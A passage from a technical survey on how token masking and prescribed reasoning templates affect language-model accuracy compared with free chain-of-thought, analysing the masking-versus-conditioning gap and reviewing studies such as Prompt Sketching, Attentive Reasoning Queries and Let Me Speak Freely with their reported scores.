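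The other condition is Nguyen and colleagues' scoring rule, which counts a correct answer as wrong if it isn't in the required format. Suppose a model gives "two" a probability of 0.70, "2" a probability of 0.10, and "3" the remaining 0.20. A mask that allows only digits raises "2" from 0.10 to 0.33, which is a large gain if only digits count. But a doctor reading the output would have accepted "two" as well, so for the doctor the chance of a correct answer falls from 0.80 to 0.33. The theorem still holds, but its scoring rule matters more when a parser reads the output than when a doctor does.

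### Constraints on the reasoning itself

The proof treats R as given. Nguyen and colleagues also consider rules that determine which traces the model may write, and distinguish three cases.

If the rule excludes every trace that leads to the right answer, the model can't be right, so the constraint lowers accuracy whenever the unconstrained model had some chance of success. A template with three check lines could come close to excluding all such traces on a calculator with ten rules. The model is always right if the rule keeps only correct traces that end in the right answer, but to write such a rule, the designer would have to know the solution to each question in advance.

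Real templates keep some good traces and some bad ones, and exclude some of each. Nguyen and colleagues have no general answer for this case, and there can't be one, because accuracy can rise or fall depending on how many right and wrong answers the template keeps. Suppose a model answers the same patient's note 100 times in its own words and is right 70 times. Of the correct answers, 30 check the rules in the written order and 40 use some other order. Now suppose we keep only the answers that follow the written order. If 10 wrong answers also follow it, 30 of the remaining 40 are right, and accuracy rises to 75%. If 20 wrong answers follow it, 30 of the remaining 50 are right, and accuracy falls to 60%.

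A rule about the order of steps therefore improves accuracy on a question when the model's answers that follow that order are correct more often than its answers overall. This depends on the model and the question, so it can't be determined from the rule alone.

### Masking is not the same as discarding invalid outputs

The calculation above kept some complete answers and discarded the rest. One could apply any rule this way by generating freely until an output satisfies it. The result follows the model's distribution conditioned on validity, so valid outputs keep their probabilities relative to one another. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat this distribution as the proper target for constrained generation and prove that masking generally does not produce it.

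To sample from the conditional distribution Q one token at a time, a program would have to weight each candidate token t by what might follow it:

Q(t | y) ∝ p(t | y) · c(y, t).

Here y is the text so far, and c(y, t) is the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it continued freely after token t. Masking replaces c with 1 if a valid output is possible and 0 otherwise, so a token that leads to a valid output once in a hundred attempts gets the same value as one that does so nine times in ten.

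Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and the rule allows both. After A, the model completes the output validly with probability 0.01, and after B with probability 0.9. For simplicity, let each branch have only one valid ending. The three ways of generating then give these probabilities:

| Output | Free generation | Masking | True conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
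| A with its valid ending | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| B with its valid ending | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Invalid | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

With masking, the model still picks A 90% of the time and then has to finish with an ending it would hardly ever have written. Conditioning on a valid output lowers the probability of A to about 9% (0.009 / 0.099), because A nearly always leads to an invalid output.

If the B output is the right answer, masking raises its chance from 0.09 to 0.10. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only that the chance won't fall. Conditioning would have raised it to 0.91, so masking can be harmless compared with free generation and still be far worse than conditioning.

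The table also shows that masking can make errors harder to detect, a drawback the theorem leaves out. Without the mask, about 90% of the outputs are invalid, and a program can detect and reject them. With the mask, 90% are valid but wrong, and no format check will find them. Masking is therefore worse for someone who would otherwise have retried after an invalid output. In this example, getting a valid output would have taken about ten attempts on average, and most of the valid outputs would have been right.

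The reason is that masking doesn't raise all valid outputs equally. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the change in the odds between two valid outputs s and s′:

p′(s) / p′(s′) = [p(s) / p(s′)] · [∏ₜ Zₜ(s′) / ∏ₜ Zₜ(s)].

In free generation, B's valid output is ten times as likely as A's. The allowed probability is 0.9 on B's path and 0.01 on A's, so with the mask, the ratio of B's probability to A's becomes 10 × 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1 to 9. The lower the allowed probability on an output's path, the more the mask raises that output's probability. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the same effect as an amplification of improbable outputs.

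Park and colleagues also found this distortion in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that accepts any five-digit binary string starting with 1, plus the single string 00000. With masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model started with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the mask allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) points out that masking would produce 00000 half the time even if all 17 valid strings were equally likely, so the distortion doesn't depend on an unusual bias in the model.

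*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking and conditioning agree at a given step only when every allowed token is equally likely to lead to a valid output. It also shows that the ratio between the highest and lowest of these probabilities limits the distortion at that step. The ratio is 90 in the two-branch example. But for the patient's total, any digit from 0 to 3 completes the number, so masking and conditioning give nearly the same result if a line break is about equally likely after each digit.

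The size of the gap is less clear for realistic rules. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured it with the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The distance is 0.81 in the two-branch example. For Qwen3-8B and small JSON layouts with 3 to 24 valid strings, it was between 0.17 and 0.68. It reached 0.996 for balanced brackets with a fixed length and a limit on nesting, but this case is extreme because the model would almost never have produced a valid string unaided. These distances measure how far the probabilities move, not how many answers become wrong.

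### Why programs don't simply condition

Discarding invalid outputs gives exactly the right distribution, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no limit on how many attempts this may take. Nie and colleagues prove that computing c directly for general grammars is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem whose solutions are easy to check, even if the language model's predictions don't depend on context. When the list of valid strings is short, a program can compute c exactly, and doing so closed the gap in their JSON tests.

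Park and colleagues propose a compromise called ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking and adjusts its weights after each sample. Suppose each branch in the two-branch example needs one more token. The first sample probably takes A, and the program records that only 0.01 of the probability after A went to valid tokens. It now gives A a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, while B keeps its full 0.1 because it is still unexplored. The next sample therefore picks A only about 8% of the time. Once the program has visited B too, it has both values of c and samples correctly. Real vocabularies and long outputs create far more branches to explore, and Banerjee and colleagues object that such methods need many samples for each prompt.

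Conditioning also doesn't guarantee better answers. If the A output in the table were the right one, masking would produce it 90% of the time and conditioning only 9%. Conditioning preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, which is an advantage if the more probable ones are more likely to be correct. That seems a reasonable default assumption, but a model may also be likely to complete an output validly for reasons unrelated to its correctness.

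### How far a mask moves the model

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs*, explain the loss of accuracy in a different way. They measure how far masking moves a model from its free behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₜ q(t) · log [q(t) / p(t)].

The masked distribution has the smallest divergence from the model's own of all distributions that use only the allowed tokens. In this sense, masking is a projection onto the rule. The divergence at one step is log(1/Z), where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens under the model, which Reddy and colleagues call the feasible mass. The divergence is 0.22 (using natural logarithms) if Z is 0.80, and 4.6 if Z is 0.01. They add these divergences over a whole output, average over the outputs that the masked model produces, and call the result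 a projection tax.

In the two-branch example, the tax is 0.9 × log(1/0.01) + 0.1 × log(1/0.9), or about 4.16. Any method that produces only valid outputs has a tax of at least log(1/0.099), or about 2.31, and true conditioning has exactly this minimum. The remaining 1.84 comes from masking one step at a time.

The tax can be high without distorting the choice between valid outputs. For example, a rule might require `{"answer": …}` from a model that would otherwise write "The answer is 14." The opening brace may be very improbable, so the tax is high. But every valid output starts with the same characters, so the Z factors for those characters cancel in the odds formula and cause no gap between masking and conditioning. Reddy and colleagues instead attribute the harm to the improbable opening, which puts the model in an unfamiliar context and may change what it writes when it gets to the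 answer. Conditioning on validity wouldn't help, because it would force the same opening.

This is plausible, but their mathematics doesn't establish it. They use a standard inequality to show that if invalid outputs score zero, masking can change the expected score by at most √(tax/2). Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this limit rules nothing out once the tax reaches 2, and a single forced token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Masking also never makes a valid output less likely, so under this scoring it can only raise the expected score, and the inequality limits the size of that gain. A loss can appear only when masked answers are compared with answers outside the format, such as the one the model would have given in prose.

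The probability of the allowed tokens depends on the text before them, so a program can raise it by changing that text, without relaxing the rule. Reddy and colleagues have the model write a free draft first, then apply the mask with the draft in context. Describing the template in the prompt should also help, because it makes the template's fixed lines more probable.

### Applying the results to templates

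For a reasoning template, the most important limit of the no-harm theorem is that it holds the trace fixed. In the patient template, the theorem covers a mask on [TOTAL] after the checks are written, but not the decision to make the model write them. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time after its own reasoning, but only 80% of the time after filling in the check lines. A mask on the total might raise the 80% to 84%, consistent with the theorem, but the template would still lower accuracy by 6 percentage points.

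The same algebra applies to the whole output, including the trace, so each correctly filled template is at least as likely under the mask as in free generation from the same prompt. This guarantee is weak. In the example with 100 answers, 30 were correct and followed the written order, so masking for that order would keep accuracy at 30% or more. But the loss in accuracy is measured against free chain-of-thought, which scored 70% because the 40 correct answers in other orders also counted.

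The difference between masking and conditioning applies more directly to templates, because inserting a fixed line has the same effect as a mask that allows only that line. The packing list with two Frisbees was an example. Sketch-aware decoding avoided that repetition, but it isn't true conditioning either, because it searches for the most likely text instead of sampling text in proportion to its probability. The choice of procedure should matter little when the later lines are about equally likely whatever the model writes in the earlier gaps.

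According to the expressivity results, a template's gaps must allow enough tokens for the model's reasoning, and larger problems should get more. We can't otherwise predict from theory whether prescribed steps will make a model more or less accurate. When a template keeps some good traces and loses others, there is no general answer, and only a comparison on actual tasks can show the effect on accuracy.

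## Direct comparisons of reasoning templates with chain-of-thought

Since 2023, several research groups have compared free chain-of-thought with templates that prescribe the reasoning steps. Capable models usually scored a few points higher with the template, while weaker models often scored lower. Many of the gains are small enough to be partly due to chance, and in nearly every case the group that ran the test had also designed the template.

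### Prompt Sketching, 2023

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested their templates on eight tasks with two models, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter text-davinci-003 and the much smaller Llama-2 Chat 13B. The OpenAI runs cost about $4,000, so they limited these to 100 questions per task, compared with up to 1,000 for Llama-2. The prompts in the main experiments included no worked examples.

Most tasks used one general template, which turns chain-of-thought into a list. After "Let's think step by step", the model fills one bullet point at a time until it writes a word such as "answer" or reaches a maximum number of points. The program then inserts "Overall this means," for the model to complete, followed by a phrase that introduces the final answer. For two tasks that require tracking a changing state, the program instead gave the model the problem one sentence at a time and had it write an intermediate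 result after each.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from text-davinci-003. "Best" is the highest score among the decoding procedures tested, including the two template-level searches, VAR and BEAMVAR.

| Task | Chain-of-thought, greedy | Template, greedy | Chain-of-thought, best | Template, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date Understanding | 70 | 72 | 75 | 73 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 37 | 40 | 37 | 47 |
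| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 71 | 69 | 72 | 77 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 43 | 45 | 49 | 48 |
| GSM8K | 56 | 57 | 64 | 59 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 62 | 64 | 62 | 66 |
| Matrix Shapes | 77 | 81 | 77 | 85 |
| Information Essentiality | – | 1 | – | 25 |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that templates outperform chain-of-thought on seven of the eight tasks. Information Essentiality has no chain-of-thought score, so only seven tasks allow a comparison at all. The best template score does beat greedy chain-of-thought on all seven. But the search procedures also work on chain-of-thought, because its prompt has two gaps, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. If both sides use their best decoder, the template wins four tasks and chain-of-thought wins three. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought with BEAMVAR reached 64%, above every template result. (Chain-of-thought had four decoders to choose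 from and the template three, which slightly favours chain-of-thought.)

To see what the template contributes, we can compare greedy decoding with and without it. The template gained 1 to 4 points on six tasks and lost 2 on StrategyQA, an average gain of 1.7 points. With 700 questions in total, the standard error of that average is about 2.5 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so the true effect could easily be zero.

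The effect of the search is also unclear. BEAMVAR raised the template's average by 1.6 points over greedy decoding but lowered chain-of-thought's by 0.4, and VAR lowered the template's by 1.9. On individual tasks, the changes ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 8. When scores vary this much, picking the best decoder after seeing the results will produce some apparent gains by luck.

The largest gap in the table, 37% for chain-of-thought against 47% for the template on AQuA, has a standard error of about 7 points. The gap shrank when Beurer-Kellner and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt. With the examples, greedy chain-of-thought rose to 45% and the greedy template scored 46%. The template kept a larger lead on the other three tasks in that experiment, including 57% against 46% on Tracking Shuffled Objects, although both methods scored lower on that task than they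 had without examples.

They repeated one task, Matrix Shapes, with 1,000 questions. Chain-of-thought scored 77.9%, the greedy template 81.4%, and the template with VAR 81.7%. The lead over chain-of-thought fell from 8 points to just under 4, and the search added only 0.3 points to the greedy template's score. A lead of 3.5 to 4 points is about two standard errors at this sample size, which makes it the best evidence from the OpenAI model that a template helped.

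On Llama-2, the greedy template did better than chain-of-thought on StrategyQA (63.8% against 55.5%), GSM8K (32.0% against 27.6%) and Date Understanding (63.4% against 59.1%). The larger samples make these gains more convincing. However, chain-of-thought was a weak baseline on StrategyQA, where Llama-2 did slightly better with no reasoning (56.4%). This problem is clearer on Matrix Shapes, where the template scored 20.5% against chain-of-thought's 8.7%, but answering directly scored 22.7%.

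The main loss in accuracy was on AQuA, where Llama-2 scored 29.1% with chain-of-thought, 23.9% with the greedy template and 25.5% with the best search. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the model could not really do the task, which is plausible, since guessing among five options gives 20%. Even so, the model scored higher when it reasoned in its own words.

They attribute the gains to the template keeping the form of the reasoning constant, whereas free chain-of-thought takes a seemingly random form on each question, sometimes prose and sometimes a list. One of their GSM8K examples asks how much money four girls raised in total. In its free answer, text-davinci-003 added up the amounts for only two of the girls. With the template, it listed all four amounts and gave a total of $2,280, which the paper marks as correct, although the amounts add up to $2,180. The model then continued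 for several pointless steps, including some algebra, apparently because the program was checking for "answer" in lower case and the model had written "Answer".

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a template that is too restrictive will impair performance, and that templates still need repeated tuning for each task. They didn't measure how performance changes as a template gets tighter, so designers can't tell from the warning how restrictive a template can be before performance suffers.

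### Questions tailored to known failures

The templates above could fit many tasks. In *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025) instead wrote detailed questions for one kind of software. They have a commercial interest in the result because they work at Emcie, the company behind Parlant, the customer-service agent framework in which they ran their tests.

A business that uses Parlant writes guidelines of the form "When X, then Y". Deciding which apply can be difficult. If a customer is ordering a pizza, a guideline to offer a two-for-one deal should apply once, but a guideline never to recommend pineapple should apply throughout the order.

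The template is a JSON object whose field names are questions or short instructions. For each guideline, the model copies out the condition and explains whether it currently holds, then copies out the action and decides whether it is a one-off or a continuing duty. If the agent has already acted on the guideline, the model records whether it did so partly or fully, whether any missing part is cosmetic or functional, and whether the guideline should apply again. After these steps, the model scores the guideline's relevance from 1 to 10, and the program activates guidelines that score 6 or more. A separate template for writing the reply has the model list every fact and service in its draft, name the source of each, and revise the draft up to five times.

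The copying is meant to make each instruction reappear just before the model needs it, because language models tend to make better use of text near the end of their context. Karov and colleagues did not test whether this is why the method works.

They ran 87 scenarios five times each with GPT-4o, and another language-model call judged most of the replies against fixed criteria. The table gives the percentage of successful runs:

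| Method | Choosing guidelines | Whole system | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.4 | 85.3 | 81.5 |
| Free chain-of-thought | 80.9 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
| Template questions | 84.2 | 92.2 | 90.2 |

Overall, the template beat chain-of-thought by 4.1 points, or about 18 of 435 runs. Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent, so the standard error is somewhere between 2 and 5 points.

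A bigger concern is that the two methods used different kinds of examples in their prompts. The template's examples showed its questions with good answers filled in, while the chain-of-thought examples showed only the final response, without the written-out steps of the original method. Some of the 4.1 points may come from the examples rather than the template.

The template also led to more reasoning in two of the three parts of the system. GPT-4o averaged 596 tokens with the template and 330 with chain-of-thought when writing replies, and 550 and 180 when choosing tools. When selecting guidelines, it used fewer tokens with the template (289 against 405) but still scored 3.4 points higher, so extra length cannot explain that result.

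The scenarios that only the template passed mostly concerned either guidelines that might need to apply again or invented facts and services, which are the problems the template's questions target. Karov and colleagues see this as the method's strength, and I agree for a company that knows how its agent fails. But they also call for tests on scenarios that weren't used to develop the questions, which suggests that some of the 87 were. We can't tell from these results how well such a template would handle failures its designers hadn't anticipated.

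### Seven steps for calling a function

A function call is a language model's request to another program, containing a function's name and values for its parameters. In *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates*, Dang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a seven-step template for making these calls. The model identifies candidate functions, decides whether they are relevant, reads their documentation, extracts parameter values from the user's request, converts them to the right type where necessary, drafts the call and checks it. The template is part of the prompt, so nothing forces the model to follow it.

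They tested it on two benchmarks, BFCL-v2 and Nexus, against an instruction to think step by step and against no reasoning. Their study covers more models than the two above:

| Model | BFCL-v2: none | BFCL-v2: chain-of-thought | BFCL-v2: template | Nexus: none | Nexus: chain-of-thought | Nexus: template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 34.0 | 35.3 | 36.2 |
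| Llama-3-70B | 71.5 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.3 | 62.3 | 73.3 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 40.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58.9 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 22.1 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 33.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.6 | 48.9 | 46.9 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 20.8 |

The template beat chain-of-thought for five of the seven models on BFCL-v2 and for six on Nexus. Its average lead on BFCL-v2 is 2.4 points, but only 0.9 points without Qwen-2.5-14B. Qwen did best on that benchmark with no reasoning, so the template lowered its accuracy, though by less than chain-of-thought did. Dang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had trained so heavily on direct function calls that any reasoning interfered with its answers. The gains on Nexus are spread more evenly across the models.

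Some of the benefit may come from the template's instructions rather than from writing out the steps. In another setup, GPT-4o had the template in its prompt but produced only the function call. It scored 80.3 on BFCL-v2, compared with 78.8 when told to think step by step and 74.8 with neither. The template seems to have worked as a checklist of things to consider.

Mistral-7B is the exception. On BFCL-v2 it scored lower with the template than with chain-of-thought, and far higher with no reasoning than with either. Dang and colleagues read its outputs and found that it struggled to follow the template and made formatting errors. They then trained it on about 10,800 examples in which a stronger model, such as GPT-4o-mini, had worked through the seven steps, after which its score rose from 46.9 to 71.4.

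Most of that rise came from training on the task. Mistral-7B reached 66.5 after training on function calls without any reasoning, and 69.2 after training on free chain-of-thought. The template's advantage over free chain-of-thought was therefore 2.2 points, and it was less than 1 point for the other three trained models. On Nexus, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B scored lower after training on the template than they had with the template in the prompt. Dang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of nested calls (one call inside another) in the training data.

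They also trained models on two alternatives to the detailed seven-step template. On a differently weighted average of BFCL-v2, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.1 with the detailed template, 71.3 with a simpler one and 70.2 with a third. Training on free chain-of-thought gave 73.3, which only the detailed template beat. Mistral-7B scored between 60.6 and 69.9 with the three templates and 67.1 with free chain-of-thought. The choice of template mattered more than the choice between a template and free reasoning. Both models were better at recognising irrelevant functions with the simpler template than with the detailed one.

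### Structure snowballing

All the templates so far, apart from those of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, relied on the model to follow them. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, used a mask to enforce a template for how a model diagnoses its own mistakes, and accuracy fell. Qwen3-8B had several attempts at each question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. After a failed attempt, it wrote a reflection that it could read before trying again.

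In the control condition, the model wrote its reflection as free text. In the other condition, the mask allowed only a JSON object with an error type and a rule for correcting the error. The model had to choose one of five error types: looking in the wrong passage, failing to link one passage to the next, inventing facts, drawing a faulty inference, or giving a correct answer in the wrong format.

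The model solved 50 of 100 questions with free reflections and 38 with the template. With the template, it failed 23 questions that it had solved with free reflections and solved 11 that it had previously failed. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.059). In 96 of the 100 cases, the model first diagnosed a formatting error, and in 58 it repeated that diagnosis until its attempts ran out. Zhou calls this pattern "structure snowballing", in which a superficial diagnosis leads to a superficial correction, which fails and leads to the same diagnosis again.

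The way Zhou selected the questions makes the size of the loss hard to interpret. The sample combined 55 questions that free reflection had solved in an earlier run with 45 that it had not, so the control score mostly reflects this mix. The template failed on 46% of the questions that the control solved and solved 22% of those that it didn't. If these rates held, the template would score higher than free reflection in any sample where free reflection solved fewer than about a third of the questions.

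Many of the formatting diagnoses may also have been right. One question was over how many centuries some dwellings were built. The model answered "Three", and the program marked this wrong because the reference answer was "three centuries". With free reflection, the model wrote that its answer was essentially correct and gave it again. With the template, it diagnosed a formatting error, changed its answer to "Three centuries" and passed. Zhou acknowledges that such strict matching probably produced many of the failures in the sample.

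Still, the repeated diagnoses show how a template can fail when a model fills in a required field without reasoning about the answer. Zhou attributes this to the limited capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, which is possible, but the experiment included no larger model for comparison. The schema may also have contributed, because it had no field for analysing the failed attempt before choosing an error type.

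*Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a schema for logic problems that does leave such room, because every goal, derivation and verdict begins with a free-text field for reasoning. The model's provider enforces the JSON where possible. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of chain-of-thought on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. The tasks differ too much from Zhou's for a direct comparison, but the result fits the theoretical argument that a fixed structure is much less likely to do harm if it includes space to reason.

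### Guidance drawn from successful reasoning

Designers wrote all of these templates by hand, but Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) derived theirs from data in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They used GPT-4.1 to label 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or breaking a problem into parts, in about 170,000 text traces from 16 models. For each type of problem, they then built a chain of up to seven elements. The chain starts with the opening element most strongly associated with correct answers, and each later element is chosen by following the transition most strongly associated with correct answers.

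Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each chain into plain instructions, which Li and colleagues put before the problem. For a moral or political dilemma, for example, the instructions are to identify the competing positions, generate possible resolutions, and then work out the consequences of each. The model can ignore these instructions, just as it can ignore the function-calling template.

The experiment used 15 open reasoning models, which write a long stretch of private reasoning before their visible reply. Each model answered 50 problems of each of 11 types, with and without the guidance. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the models split into three groups by their accuracy without guidance. Well-structured problems, such as algorithms and word problems, have clear goals and known methods. Ill-structured ones include dilemmas, case analyses and design tasks.

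| Model | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weakest group* | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −9.5 | +2.7 | −10.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | −13.1 | −7.3 | −15.3 |
| DeepHermes-3-Llama-3-8B | +1.8 | −22.7 | +21.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +6.7 | +17.3 | +10.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −4.0 | −3.3 | −2.0 |
| *Middle group* | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −8.0 | +2.0 | −20.7 |
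| s1.1-32B | +1.8 | +12.7 | +9.3 |
| Olmo-3-32B | +9.1 | +4.0 | +12.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +0.7 | +4.0 | +2.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +1.5 | +0.7 | +10.0 |
| *Strongest group* | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | +6.5 | +9.3 | +10.7 |
| OpenThinker-32B | +5.3 | +12.7 | +9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.8 | +2.0 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | +8.0 | −0.7 | +17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +6.0 | +4.0 |

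Averaged over all the models, the guidance raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. Eleven models gained and four lost, and the four that lost all have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Li and colleagues think that following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding, so the plan distracts a weak model more than it helps. That would also explain Mistral-7B's trouble with function calls. But size doesn't fully explain the results, because Olmo-3-7B gained more than most of the larger models.

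Across all models, accuracy rose by 10 points on dilemmas but fell by 5.7 on logic problems and 5.1 on decision problems. In the strongest group, the gain on dilemmas was 18.8 points, the largest average gain for any type of problem.

The way Li and colleagues selected problems may exaggerate the benefit for strong models. For each model, they chose problems so that it had originally answered half of them correctly and half incorrectly. If guidance corrected 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoiled 10% of its right ones, accuracy on this sample would rise by 10 points. But if the model normally got 80% of such problems right, the same guidance would lower its accuracy by 2 points. For weak models, the selection makes guidance look worse than it would in normal use. Average accuracy in the full collection was between 52% and 62%, depending on how well-structured the problems were, so the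 distortion is probably modest for most of the models.

The other concern is with problems that have no verifiable answer, which include most of the dilemmas. For these, the judge (GPT-4.1) compared each reply with a reference answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance. Guided replies may therefore have scored higher partly because they resembled Claude's way of approaching a dilemma. Li and colleagues did not test for this effect, but it can't explain the 5.9-point gain on well-structured problems, where most answers are verifiable.

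A designer can also put the template inside a reasoning model's private reasoning. *Retrieval-of-Thought* (2025) does this with templates retrieved from a store of earlier solutions. With these templates, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters roughly matched the accuracy of other methods on competition mathematics while writing far fewer tokens.

### No common baseline

"Chain-of-thought" means something different in each study, so it would be a mistake to average these results into a single loss of accuracy. For Beurer-Kellner and colleagues and for Dang and colleagues, it was a brief instruction to think step by step. Karov and colleagues added examples that left out the reasoning. Zhou compared free and structured reflections on a failed answer, and Li and colleagues measured against the private reasoning their models had learned in training.

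*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measures how much 29 open models gain from chain-of-thought, and averages each result over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates because small changes in wording affect accuracy. It also uses two baselines without reasoning. In one, the prompt asks for only the final answer. In the other, a program writes the opening of the answer and, on most of the benchmarks, stops the model after 16 more tokens. The main comparisons in this section compare one or a few templates with a single chain-of-thought prompt, so a difference of two points could come from the wording of the templates or the prompt.

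The templates received more work than the instruction to think step by step. Karov and colleagues built theirs around failures they had seen in practice, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect designers to refine templates over several rounds. None of them describes a similar effort to improve that instruction. This difference probably biases the results towards templates, though by an unknown amount.

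Small changes can also remove a template's advantage. *TORSO* (2025) tested a template with two labelled parts, reasoning and answer. The template scored 82.7% on GSM8K, compared with 77.3% for chain-of-thought with five worked examples. When arbitrary markers replaced the two labels, the score fell to 74.9%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the STAR template lost its benefit inside a longer production prompt that included an instruction to give the conclusion first. A good result for one template in a simple prompt is therefore weak evidence about another template, or about the same one in a different setting.

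Finally, the tasks cover only a small part of what people use language models for, and most of the models are small or date from 2025 or earlier. Only Zhou and Beurer-Kellner et al. guaranteed that the prescribed structure would appear in the output. The other main comparisons requested certain steps without enforcing them, so a model could depart from steps that didn't help. Strict enforcement prevents this, so the same template could reduce accuracy more.

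## The dispute over whether output formats harm reasoning

The best-known dispute about structure and accuracy concerns the layout of the output rather than the choice of reasoning steps. It began when Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (August 2024) that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON.

Tam and colleagues compared ordinary prose with three levels of format restriction. At the loosest level, the model answered in prose and then converted its answer into the required format. At the middle level, they prompted the model to use JSON, XML or YAML, with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. The strictest level was JSON mode, a setting that model providers offer for producing valid JSON. They assumed that it worked by masking.

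They tested five small or cheap models of the time on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. Besides GSM8K, the reasoning tasks were Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of several names joined together, and Shuffled Objects, which asks who holds what after a series of swaps. One of the classification tasks, DDXPlus, asks for a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases. Each score is an average over several wordings of the prompt, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three models with published JSON-mode scores:

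| Task | Model | Prose | JSON, by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last Letter | Llama-3-8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
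| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| DDXPlus | Llama-3-8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Tam and colleagues conclude that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more. The table mostly supports this, but Llama did better on GSM8K in JSON mode than with an instruction alone, and Gemini gained almost 12 points on Last Letter when the prompt asked for JSON. On DDXPlus, all three models did better with JSON than in prose. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format narrowed the set of possible answers. If so, it was acting partly as a validity constraint.

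Some of the losses came from outputs that couldn't be parsed. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON, but the parser couldn't read 60% of its JSON outputs, which is enough to account for nearly the whole drop. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the two fields, Claude scored 87.0%. Parsing failures don't explain Llama's 42-point loss on Last Letter with the JSON instruction, since only 0.15% of those outputs failed to parse.

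### Answer first or reasoning first

The order of the output fields is a simpler explanation for the near-zero scores on Last Letter. Tam and colleagues found that every one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode outputs gave the answer before the reason, so the model was answering without reasoning first.

The same thing could happen with the patient score. These two JSON objects contain the same information:

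```
{"total": 2, "checks": "38.6 is above 38, yes; 84 is not above 90, no; 24 is above 20, yes"}

{"checks": "38.6 is above 38, yes; 84 is not above 90, no; 24 is above 20, yes", "total": 2}
```

Most software treats the two layouts as identical because the order of fields in a JSON object carries no meaning. But the order determines which text the model can use when it writes the total. If x is the prompt with the patient's note and C is the text of the checks, the model draws the total from p(total | x) in the first layout, where the total comes before the checks, and from p(total | x, C) in the second, where it comes after them.

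In the first layout, the model writes the checks after the total, so they can't affect it. If the model starts with a total of 3, it can write three correct checks that contradict the total, or it can write "84 is above 90, yes" to make the checks agree with it. Both outputs satisfy the format but give the wrong total. Wei and colleagues likewise found in 2022 that a chain of thought written after the answer helped no more than having none.

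A developer can avoid this by putting the reasoning field first and using a tool that enforces the order, as stop-and-go filling does automatically. The JSON-mode results on Last Letter are therefore poor evidence against templates that put the reasoning steps before the answer.

### The reply from .txt

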